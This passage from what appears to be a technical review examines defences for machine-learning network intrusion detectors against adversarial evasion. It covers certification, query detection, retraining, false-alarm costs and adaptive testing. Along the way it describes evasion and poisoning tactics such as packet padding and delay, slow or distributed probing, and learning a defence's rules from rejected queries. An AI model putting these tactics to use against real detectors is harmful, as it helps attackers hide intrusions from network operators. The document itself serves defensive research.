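Using more copies would also take longer. For each model and dataset, Li needed one to two hours to certify 120 to 168 flows at three noise levels. That might be acceptable for testing a detector, but it is far too slow for live traffic.

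The list of controllable features also leaves a large gap in the certificate. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Li excludes timing statistics that cover both directions of traffic because the attacker cannot set them precisely, but the attacker can still change them by waiting. Any delay that changes an excluded feature, however short, falls outside the certificate.

### Certifying padding, delay and extra packets together

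Smoothing with continuous noise works better against padding and delay than against inserted packets. Suppose a model reads packet sizes in order, and the first four are 100, 900, 100 and 900 bytes. If an attacker inserts one 100-byte packet at the start, the first four become 100, 100, 900 and 100, so three of the four values change by 800 bytes.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including both kinds of change when generating the noisy copies, so its certificate covers padding, delay and inserted packets together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method that also combines continuous and discrete changes, but it isn't specific to network traffic.

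Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six models, including versions of Kitsune and Whisper trained on labelled traffic, using two datasets and three attacks. They report that it gives much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS or a method based on random deletions, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic. CertTA also works with models that take flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes as input, so developers don't have to redesign their detectors to use it.

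The CertTA paper reports that pairing CertTA with anomaly detectors gave consistently high protection against both mild and strong attacks. Small changes may stay within the certified region, while large ones may make the traffic unusual enough for an anomaly detector to flag. An attacker who makes large changes that closely imitate harmless traffic might still evade both.

### Writing rules and proving that the model follows them

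Smoothing certifies one input at a time, whereas formal verification can prove that a model follows a rule for every input that meets a condition. Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (University of Edinburgh, 2025), applies formal verification to small neural networks that read the sizes, timing, flags and directions of a flow's first packets.

The simplest rule covers port scans. Let *t* be the time since the last flow between the same two addresses, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be the sizes of the first three packets:

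If *t* ≤ β and *a*_*i* ≤ *s*_*i* ≤ *b*_*i* for *i* = 1, 2, 3, then the verdict is "attack".

Flood chooses the limits β, *a*_*i* and *b*_*i* based on how the scanning tool behaves. The training software then uses PGD to look for feature lists that meet the conditions but get the wrong verdict, and adds them to the training data. After training, a verifier called Marabou treats the network as a set of linear constraints and either proves the rule or finds a counterexample. If the counterexample could not be real traffic, Flood narrows the rule and tries again. Flood needed more than 40 counterexamples to refine some rules.

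Before this adversarial training, the port-scan network satisfied none of the rules, even with narrower limits. Afterwards, it satisfied the rules and classified every test flow correctly.

Flood also trained networks on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on other datasets and attacks. Flood used a tool called DetGen to generate attacks under different network conditions.

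| Test traffic | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, DetGen | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Password guessing over SSH, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Password guessing over FTP, DetGen | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The thesis describes the gain across datasets as over 35% in accuracy, but the table shows a rise of 35 to 39 points in F1. The test sets contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, so F1 would probably be lower on a real network. Accuracy on the training data fell from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96.

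The gain seems to come from the rules. Flood trained a network to resist small changes to each training flow and verified that it did, but the network's F1 on the other dataset was only 0.58.

Verification adds no delay to live traffic because developers do it before deployment. Checking all the rules took about 8 minutes for a network with 44,000 parameters. Checking one rule took 41 seconds for that network but five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million parameters. The method is therefore impractical for many modern detectors, including the language models that Li tested.

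Flood also used the verifier to look for weaknesses in a network that detects SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands through a website. Delaying packets was the most effective way to evade detection. Padding needed much larger changes, and switching unused TCP flags never worked by itself. The search took about 12 hours per flow.

Flood criticises smoothing because a ball around one flow poorly describes how traffic can vary. BARS also failed on the verified denial-of-service network. Its noise pushed most features below zero, and the software reset them to zero because their valid range is 0 to 1. The noisy copies of a flow still received the same verdict, so BARS reported radii well above 1, larger than the features' entire range. Flood accepts that BARS works as intended in more general settings.

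### Pricing each change

The limits in a rule can reflect how much a change costs the attacker. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen and colleagues (2021) build these costs into the training of decision trees. The defender sets separate costs for increasing and decreasing each feature, and the method converts them into a range of values that the attacker could reach.

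Increases and decreases need separate limits because adding bytes can be easier than removing them. The password-guessing program can easily add 1,500 client bytes, but it may be able to remove only 100 before the login stops working. A guess with 1,000 bytes could therefore end up anywhere between 900 and 2,500. To evaluate a tree split at 1,500 bytes, the training method places the guess on whichever side makes the split less useful, since the attacker could move it to either. A split on the server's bytes, which are harder to change, may then separate attacks from normal traffic better.

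This makes evasion harder but doesn't prove that the finished trees will catch every change within the ranges, which the defender would have to verify separately. How hard each change is for an attacker is also partly a matter of judgement, and Chen and colleagues' main security test involved Twitter spam, not network traffic.

### When the attacker leaves the certified set

A certificate can be valid even if attackers regularly evade the detector. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, because the guarantee rules out attacks only within a calculated region. The combined padding and delay in the earlier example lies outside that region, and the attacker has no reason to stay within it. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaded even certified detectors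 by changing real packets.

Rules have the same limitation. Flood's rule for password guessing applies only if the first ten packets have exactly the expected sizes and the next guess follows soon enough. If the guessing program pads one of those packets or waits longer between guesses, the proof no longer applies. The verified rules covered 83% of the malicious denial-of-service flows in the test data and 57% of the SSH password guesses. Flood measured this coverage on the datasets' original flows, not on flows altered to escape the rules.

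To measure how much of an attack the guarantee covers, defenders can pad, delay and split real attack traffic as much as an attacker could tolerate, then extract the features again. The measure is the share of altered flows that remain inside the certified set.

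## Limiting what an attacker can learn about the detector

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Most of the other defences weaken once an attacker learns which changes to traffic evade the detector, so defenders may try to make those changes harder to find.

An attacker who tries changes on the real detector and keeps the ones that work needs feedback from it. Attackers can alter traffic blindly, or reuse changes that evaded a substitute model, without that feedback.

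### What blocking reveals

An inline detector sits on the path into the network and drops traffic it classifies as malicious, so a sender who gets no reply can guess that the traffic was flagged. A passive detector reads a copy of the traffic and sends alerts to analysts, so an attacker who guesses a wrong password gets the server's usual rejection whether or not the attempt raised an alert.

Like Apruzzese and colleagues, elShehaby and Matrawy argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that outsiders can rarely see a detector's output. They add that an attacker with enough access to read it could use trial and error and wouldn't need sophisticated evasion methods. Liu and colleagues assume an inline detector that drops or slows malicious traffic, an assumption that matches the default settings of open-source inline products.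 Both positions are reasonable because they describe different installations.

Attackers can still learn something from a passive detector. If analysts disable an account or clean an infected machine, the attacker learns that something went wrong, but only later and without knowing which flow was responsible. An attacker might also watch indirect signs such as response times. elShehaby and Matrawy consider these unreliable because they vary with network load and hardware, and add that watching them for long periods increases the risk of discovery.

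Passive alerting lets the attack continue until someone acts. If an analyst takes an hour to respond, the password program will have made 1,800 guesses. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) suggest a compromise for online image classifiers, in which the service bans a suspicious user after a random number of further queries so that the user cannot tell which query set off the alarm.

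An attacker may not need much feedback. Liu and colleagues' attack on NetBeacon, a detector that runs on network switches, reached 89% of its final success rate with 1,000 probes. A single data-centre server handles about 500 flows a second, so counting connections would probably not reveal the probing.

### Looking for runs of similar flows

TIKI-TAKA includes a query detector, which looks for signs that someone is searching for a way past the model. An attacker who tests small changes sends many nearly identical flows. Zhang and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' method to detect them:

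1. A neural network called an encoder compresses each flow's features into three numbers.
2. The system stores these numbers for up to 500 recent flows from each IP address.
3. It compares each new flow with the 200 most similar ones in the store and averages the distances.
4. If the average is below 0.00157, it flags the address, which the operator can then block.

The encoder learns by minimising this loss:

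*L* = ‖*e*_*i* − *ẽ*_*i*‖² + max(0, 0.5² − ‖*e*_*m* − *e*_*n*‖²)

During training, the first term pulls together the encodings of a flow and a noisy copy of it. The second term pushes the encodings of two unrelated flows apart until they are at least 0.5 from each other.

The encoder placed about 86% of similar pairs in the training data closer together than the threshold, but it did the same for 10% of unrelated pairs. Averaging the distance to the 200 nearest neighbours makes false matches less likely. Among 500 unrelated flows, only about 50 should be within the threshold of a new flow, so the average should usually stay above it.

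The five attacks in TIKI-TAKA averaged between 357 and 94,905 queries to disguise one flow from an undefended model that only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic. The query detector stopped four of them at query 201, the earliest it can fire, and the fifth by query 208. When Zhang and colleagues added it to models that had already undergone ensemble adversarial training, average attack success fell by 12.4 percentage points, from about 17% to 5%. When the models also had to identify the type of attack, it fell by 8.6 points, from about 13% to 5%. Most of the remaining successes needed only one query, because the models missed those flows even before they were altered.

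Zhang and colleagues report no false positives, but this is weak evidence that the system would produce none on a real network. They simulated ordinary traffic with the training set, and they chose the store size and the number of neighbours partly because those settings produced no false positives on it. Traffic from one address is often much more repetitive than a mixture of flows from a whole dataset. A monitoring program that checks the same server once a minute would send 200 nearly identical flows in under three and a half hours, and the system might block it. Blocking an address can also cut off everyone else who shares it.

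### Slow or distributed probing

The query detector keeps a separate history for each address. If ten infected machines shared 1,000 probes equally, each would send 100, and no address would reach the 200 similar flows needed for an alert. Slow probing could also avoid an alert, because each history covers only a set period. Zhang and colleagues tested neither tactic, but they did allow for an attacker who mixes probes with unrelated traffic by storing 500 flows instead of 200.

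Chen and colleagues measure the burden on the attacker by the number of accounts the system forces them to create. An online service can make accounts hard to create, for example by requiring a valid credit card, but someone who runs a botnet already has plenty of addresses. *Blacklight* (2020) also criticises Chen and colleagues' detector for clearing its history after each detection, which means it catches only a small share of an attack's queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing the same.

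*Blacklight* compares each query with those from all users, so spreading queries across accounts does not help an attacker. On a company network, however, a shared history would contain hundreds of similar logins by different employees. A looser definition of "similar" catches more probes but also more ordinary traffic. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect.

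Attackers can also learn a query detector's rules from the queries it rejects. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this method against *Blacklight* and three other defences for image and malware classifiers, and raised attack success to almost 100%.

Similarity between queries may work better as one signal among several. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attacks evaded earlier query-history defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded a defence that combined several kinds of analysis at most about 18% of the time. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to network traffic.

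### Misleading the attacker

Defenders can also make feedback less reliable. One method adds noise to a model's confidence scores, but attackers on a network rarely see scores. False verdicts are more relevant, though a few may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the feedback wrong, attack success fell by only 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. To give false verdicts, an inline detector would have to drop harmless traffic or let malicious traffic through. If it gave everyone false verdicts at that 5% rate, one harmless connection in 20 would fail.

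Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, propose Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), which adds noise to the features before the model reads them. Despite the name, it does not alter the training data. AFP first records normal traffic and normal values for signals such as response time and processor use. If those signals suddenly shift, it looks for features that have also moved away from normal and adds more noise to them:

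ε_*i* = ε_base + α · δ_*i*

The noise added to feature *i* is a random number between −ε_*i* and ε_*i*. ε_base is the minimum noise level, δ_*i* measures how far the feature has moved from normal, and α controls how strongly AFP reacts. If ε_base is 0.05 seconds, α is 0.1 and durations have risen by 2 seconds, then ε_*i* is 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 seconds, and the model might receive a four-second login's duration as anything from 3.75 to 4.25 seconds.

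Ennaji and colleagues say that the noise affects only features that do not directly influence the verdict. But the noise can hardly mislead an attacker who learns from verdicts unless it changes some of them, and then the detector may also make more mistakes.

They tested AFP on a random forest with CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Accuracy rose under all three types of attack, but the share of attacks detected fell.

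| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Attacks detected without AFP | Attacks detected with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing through indirect signals | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

The higher accuracy is misleading. About 89% of the flows were harmless, so a detector that labeled every flow harmless would match AFP's 89.1% accuracy under probing. For transferred attacks, AFP raised the share of attacks missed from 5% to 58%. The paper's text gives accuracy in that test as 89.1% instead of 61.5%, but the drop in detection is the same either way. The boundary test used only 100 flows, so its 1% detection rate and 90% accuracy cannot both be correct.

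AFP appears to have a negligible effect on ordinary traffic, but it activated for only 100 of 1,314,720 flows. With AFP installed, the detector was 99.3% accurate, caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless flows, but these figures mostly reflect its performance without AFP. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that more aggressive, constant noise could make the detector classify all attacks as harmless. The low detection rates in their tests suggest that AFP may already have had a similar effect.

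### Retraining the detector every day

A defender can also update the model so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, retraining three models daily over three days. Each update used a random sample of the new day's data combined with data from earlier days, so the models would not forget older attacks. The training data contained no adversarial examples.

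The attacks used FGSM, PGD and BIM to alter feature lists, with full knowledge of the first day's model. Attacks on the retrained models relied on the same knowledge, which was by then outdated. The table shows the share of attack flows that each model missed under PGD.

| Model | Up-to-date knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
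| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |

FGSM and BIM also lost most of their effect. elShehaby and Matrawy altered the harmless flows as well, which caused many false alarms. The reported figures imply that, under PGD, the convolutional network wrongly flagged about 75% of these harmless flows at first, then 11% and 4% after retraining.

After one update, the support vector machine's results under all three attacks matched its results on unaltered traffic to three decimal places. Such a complete recovery is odd, especially since the new training data overlapped with the old. Different days in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain different attacks, so the models may have changed more than they would on a network with steadier traffic.

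Retraining helps only while the attacker's knowledge is out of date. Liu and colleagues' attack typically adapted to a detector within an hour, which would leave the attacker most of the day to use the results before a daily update. More frequent updates would shorten that period, but elShehaby and Matrawy tested only daily ones. They also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes such as random padding, because these do not depend on the model's details. An update can also make the model miss altered traffic that it used to catch.

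### When the attacker helps to write the training data

A detector that retrains on live traffic gives anyone who can send packets to the network a chance to poison its training data. elShehaby and Matrawy describe poisoning but do not test whether an attacker could carry it out through daily retraining.

The danger depends on how the operator labels new traffic. If the system treats every flow without an alert as harmless, password guesses that evade the current model are used to train the next one as examples of harmless logins. The next model may then miss guesses that are slightly less well disguised, and the error can grow with each update. A thousand mislabelled guesses might be only 1% of a day's training data but most of the examples of that kind of login.

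Mixing in older data, as elShehaby and Matrawy did, may dilute the attacker's flows, but those flows will eventually become part of the older data too. Safer options include having analysts check a sample of the labels and holding new traffic back from training for a few days in case later evidence reveals an attack. Before each update goes live, the operator can also test the new model on a fixed set of known attacks, both altered and unaltered, and keep the old model if detection falls. These checks slow the updates, so what an attacker has learned about the detector stays useful for longer.

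### What secrecy adds

Withholding scores and verdicts has few drawbacks, and it makes an attacker's search for a change that evades the detector slower and less certain. Probing more often or for longer also gives defenders more chances to notice the attacker. Even partial secrecy may therefore be worthwhile, especially when an operator can use passive alerts without leaving urgent attacks unblocked.

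Keeping the detector's details secret does not stop attackers from altering traffic in ways that work without feedback from it. In Han and colleagues' tests on Kitsune, attackers who knew none of the detector's features could still hide much of their traffic. Replacing the model may not help much either, because traffic altered to evade one model often evades others.

A detector's details are also hard to make secret again once they leak, for instance when an attacker buys and studies the same product. Cryptographers avoid a similar problem by designing systems that stay secure when everything except a key is public, and the owner can replace a stolen key. Most detectors have no equivalent of that key. Liu and colleagues suggest randomly varying the model's structure or parameters while it runs, which would force an attacker to find changes to the traffic that work against many versions at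 once, but they leave this for future work.

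## What the defences cost in false alarms

Several defences catch more altered attacks by raising more alerts, some of them on harmless traffic. Harmless flows vastly outnumber attacks on most networks, so a false-positive rate of only 1% or 5% can produce more false alerts than analysts have time to read.

### One network with 10 million flows a day

Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that MANDA detects 98.4% of altered flows and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose a test with those rates runs on a network that carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious and all 1,000 have been altered by attackers. Each day it would catch 984 malicious flows and flag about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its alerts would be right.

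With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day, and 9% of its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one false alert per 10,000 harmless flows.

The share of alerts that are right is the detector's precision:

precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and π is the share of flows that are malicious, which is 0.0001 on this network. Because π is so small, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising detection from 98.4% to 100% would add 16 true alerts a day, while halving the 5% false-positive rate would remove 250,000 false ones.

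People often judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation where 2 of every 100,000 events are intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expects that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

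Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), argue that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little.

### How many alerts analysts can handle

If analysts worked eight-hour shifts and could dismiss each alert in one minute, the network above would need about 1,040 of them at the 5% rate and 23 at the 0.1% rate. One minute is optimistic, since a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey of security operations centres (SOCs).

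Surveys give different figures for how many alerts these centres receive. Prophet Security reports a median of about 100 a day and a mean close to 1,000. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a Ponemon Institute survey found an average of 4,330 a day, of which seven staff members investigated 37%. Companies that sell AI tools for this work paid for both surveys. A few very large organisations can also raise an average.

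In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alert load at a supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. Between late 2020 and mid-2022, the centre's network monitoring tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, leaving almost 14,000 a day for the team.

Only 0.01% of the alerts came from attacks that succeeded. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the rest. A more accurate model would not necessarily remove the benign triggers, because these detections were correct and only someone who knew the organisation could tell that the activity was acceptable.

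Too many alerts can also delay the response to a real attack. In one case, an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines. The first alert came at 3:44 am, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until 7:11. By then, the server had set off about 1,100 alerts, while an average machine set off 0.14 in four hours. Grouping alerts by machine could have made this attack stand out.

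Operators may also respond to false alerts by telling the system to ignore certain activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An attacker whose traffic fits an old exclusion would raise no alert.

### What a defence adds to the load

Retraining on obfuscated attacks raised the false-positive rate by 0.1 to 1.48 percentage points for four of the models that Homoliak and colleagues tested. On the network with 10 million flows, that would mean about 10,000 to 148,000 more false alerts a day. Only 1,000 of those flows are malicious, so each extra attack caught would come with at least 10 more false alerts, or at least 148 at the upper end of the range. Voting can also add false alerts. If the system raises an alert whenever any one of three detectors flags a flow, and each detector flags 0.1% of harmless flows,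 the operator could get up to 30,000 false alerts a day.

A second test costs less if it examines only some of the traffic. Suppose the main detector alerts on scores of 0.80 or more, and the day's flows score as follows:

| Score | Malicious flows | Harmless flows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 700 | 10,000 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Below 0.60 | 100 | 9,939,000 |

The operator adds a slower model that detects 98.4% of the attacks it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless flows. The result depends on which flows the model examines.

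| Flows the second model examines | Number examined | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 | 10,000 |
| All flows the main detector passed | 9,989,300 | 995 | 509,450 |
| Only flows scoring 0.60 to 0.80 | 50,200 | 897 | 12,500 |
| Only flagged flows, to confirm the alert | 10,700 | 689 | 500 |

Checking the borderline flows finds 197 more attacks but adds 2,500 false alerts, or about 13 for each attack. Extending the check to everything the main detector passed finds another 98 attacks but adds almost 497,000 false alerts, or about 5,000 for each.

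Checking only flagged flows removes 95% of the false alerts, and more than half of the remaining alerts are correct. However, it cannot catch any of the 300 attacks that the main detector missed, and it wrongly dismisses 11 that the detector caught.

The borderline check also skips traffic that scores below 0.60, so an attacker who can push the score that low has to evade only the main detector. In the earlier example, the password guess scored 0.70 with padding, 0.60 with delay and 0.30 with both. The second model would check the first two versions but not the third.

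*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) found a similar weakness in malware detection. The system that was most robust to almost every kind of attack tested did not rely on a threshold to filter files before the later stages. In a traffic detector, an operator could reduce this weakness by also sending a small random sample of low-scoring flows to the second model.

The table probably overstates the benefit of the second model, because it assumes the same error rates for all flows. Models often wrongly flag the same harmless flows, as they did in TIKI-TAKA, so the second model's false-positive rate could be well above 5% among flagged and borderline flows.

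### What accuracy and F1 hide

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. The table compares the two false-positive rates from the start of this section on such a test set and on the full network, with a detection rate of 98.4% in every case.

| Measure | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced test | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| F1, balanced test | 0.97 | 0.99 |
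| Accuracy, full network | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| F1, full network | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| False alerts a day | 500,000 | 10,000 |

One detector raises 50 times as many false alerts as the other, yet the two look almost equally good on the balanced test. Accuracy on the full network is also a poor guide, because a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

A test set that contains only attacks, like the altered botnet flows in Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, cannot measure false positives. Every alert is correct, so even a detector that flags everything has 100% precision. Evasion studies are especially prone to this problem because researchers often alter a set of attacks and count how many the detector still catches.

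### A stress test that kept the harmless traffic

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) avoided this problem by mixing 15,000 altered attack flows with 15,000 unaltered harmless ones. It compared XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, with RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each flow as a line of text listing its features. Both were trained on a 29-feature version of UNSW-NB15.

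The attack moves each malicious flow towards the average harmless flow:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + εμ

Here *x* is the original flow, μ is the average harmless flow and ε is the strength of the attack. If a flow has 1,000 client bytes and the harmless average is 6,000, an attack of strength 0.2 raises the count to 2,000. Atif and Ali let the attack change 23 features, kept packet and byte counts as whole numbers, and did not let it change categories such as the protocol.

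XGBoost wrongly flagged 0.57% of the harmless flows and RoBERTa 0.81%. The table gives their F1 scores and the detection rates that these figures imply.

| Strength | F1, XGBoost | F1, RoBERTa | Attacks detected, XGBoost | Attacks detected, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
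| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 | 49.0% | 86.7% |

The false-positive rates stayed the same at every strength because the harmless flows, the models and the thresholds never changed. The rates were fairly low, so RoBERTa cannot have caught altered attacks by flagging nearly everything.

RoBERTa came close to doing that on another network. When Atif and Ali tested the same models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic, both detected 87% of attacks, but XGBoost wrongly flagged 27% of harmless flows and RoBERTa 78%. RoBERTa's F1 was still 0.66, which looks only mediocre. On the network with 10 million flows, that rate of false alarms would produce about 7.8 million false alerts a day.

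Even at the lower false-alarm rates from the evasion test, XGBoost would raise about 57,000 false alerts a day on that network and RoBERTa about 81,000. RoBERTa is also thousands of times slower than XGBoost. It processes roughly 100 flows a second, so it might not keep up with the network's average of 116, but it could check the 50,200 borderline flows from the earlier example within minutes.

The test leaves some doubt about how much more robust RoBERTa is. Atif and Ali did not compare the models at the same false-positive rate, which would have meant lowering XGBoost's threshold until it also flagged 0.81% of harmless flows. On a dataset this easy to classify, a small rise in false positives might allow a much lower threshold and catch many more altered attacks. They also trained RoBERTa only once and altered feature lists rather than packets. Some of the changes may be impossible in real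 traffic, so they call the results an upper bound on robustness, but impossible changes would tend to make the models look less robust.

### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Lowering the alert threshold can make a defence look better without making the model more robust. In the second-test example, the main detector misses 300 of the 1,000 altered attacks at a threshold of 0.80 but only 100 at 0.60, so the attack success rate falls from 30% to 10%. The same change raises false alerts from 10,000 to 60,000 a day.

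The same effect appears in image recognition. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of adversarial images at several thresholds. Allowing more false positives made the system more accurate under attack and less accurate on ordinary images.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by setting every defence to the same false-positive rate before comparing detection. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) choose each threshold on harmless validation traffic, as Zaro did. With a limit of 1%, at most 200 of 20,000 samples may set off an alert.

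A stricter limit on false alarms can reduce detection only slightly. In one test without evasion, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% cut the expected false alerts from about 7,400 to 313 an hour, while the share of attacks missed rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Detection of altered attacks might fall more, because a stricter limit means a higher alert threshold, and attackers try to push their scores just below it.

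Zaro's false-positive rate rose above its limit on later traffic. Alemayehu and colleagues calculate that, even if the traffic did not change, a threshold set this way would produce a rate above the limit about half the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would mean allowing only 176 alerts among the 20,000 validation samples instead of 200. The error can be much larger on traffic from another day: one of their neural networks, set to flag 1% of harmless samples, flagged 45% on a different day's data, although they attribute most of this to the shuffled order of one file. Studies should therefore report the false-positive rate on the test traffic as well as the intended limit.

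Attack success rates can mislead even when the detectors' false-positive rates match. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 unaltered attacks but misses 450 of those 900 once they are altered, an attack success rate of 50%. Detector B catches only the 500 most obvious attacks and misses 100 of those once they are altered, a rate of 20%. B misses more altered attacks in total, 600 compared with 550 for A, even though its lower attack success rate makes it look more robust.

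*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) makes success rates comparable by attacking only the malware samples that every defence originally detects. This leaves out the harder samples that only the better detectors catch. Also reporting the total number of missed attacks would show this difference between detectors.

The test set also has to be large enough to measure a false-positive rate as low as a real network needs. If a detector raises no false alerts on 15,000 independent harmless flows, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.02%. On the network with 10 million flows, that rate would produce 2,000 false alerts a day, twice the number of attacks.

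## Testing defences against attackers who know about them

Even at a matched false-positive rate, a defence may look strong only because the attack used to test it was weak. Researchers often test a new defence by replaying an attack built against an undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed to get around the finished defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the attacker know how the defence works and be limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what attackers know and can do.

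### What a replayed attack can miss

When elShehaby and Matrawy tested feature removal with random padding, the 0% success rate followed from the design.

Suppose a detector uses only three features of a password guess: the server's packet count, the server's byte count and the number of recent connections to the login service. Replaying the padding attack would give a 0% success rate whether or not the detector was robust. A tester who knew the three features would instead request the website's home page after each guess to raise both server counts, and guess more slowly to lower the connection count. The test would then measure how often these changes hide the guesses and how much they slow the attack.

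elShehaby and Matrawy describe their defence as independent of what the attacker knows, yet their threat model assumes an attacker who does not know which features the detector uses. The description is accurate only for features that no attacker can move, and a padding test cannot identify those.

Many studies rerun a standard attack, such as PGD, on the defended model. This is better than a replay because the attack can respond to the model it faces, but it may still miss a weakness specific to the defence. For example, ordinary PGD tries only to fool the main model, while an attacker evading MANDA must also keep MANDA's own scores low.

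### Broken defences in image recognition

Image-recognition researchers learned to test defences against attackers who know about them after a series of defences failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the adversarial-image detectors they examined. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

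Some of these detectors closely resemble network defences. One, by Grosse and colleagues, trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in a separate class, as Alatawi's ensemble does. It caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the defended model, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against the undefended model.

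Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, randomly switches off parts of a neural network and measures how much the output varies. Its formula is almost the same as that of MANDA's noise test. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it did poorly. The detector still caught 60% of the images, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. They then gave the search a better goal, and 98% of the images got through.

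Athalye and colleagues next examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly. All seven had made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so methods such as PGD failed to find damaging changes that still existed. One of the seven turned each pixel into a row of yes-or-no values and added adversarial training. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and cut that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The two defences that performed as their developers claimed both relied on adversarial training, although the developers of one had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack.

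Almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected 13 of these defences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They bypassed every one and found that most added no robustness.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but it does not protect against kinds of change not included in the training. Certificates from randomised smoothing also hold, but they usually do not cover every change too small for a person to notice.

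These success rates may not apply to network intrusion detection, where attackers can make larger changes but only to some measurements. The testing mistakes are more likely to apply.

### Signs that the attack was weak

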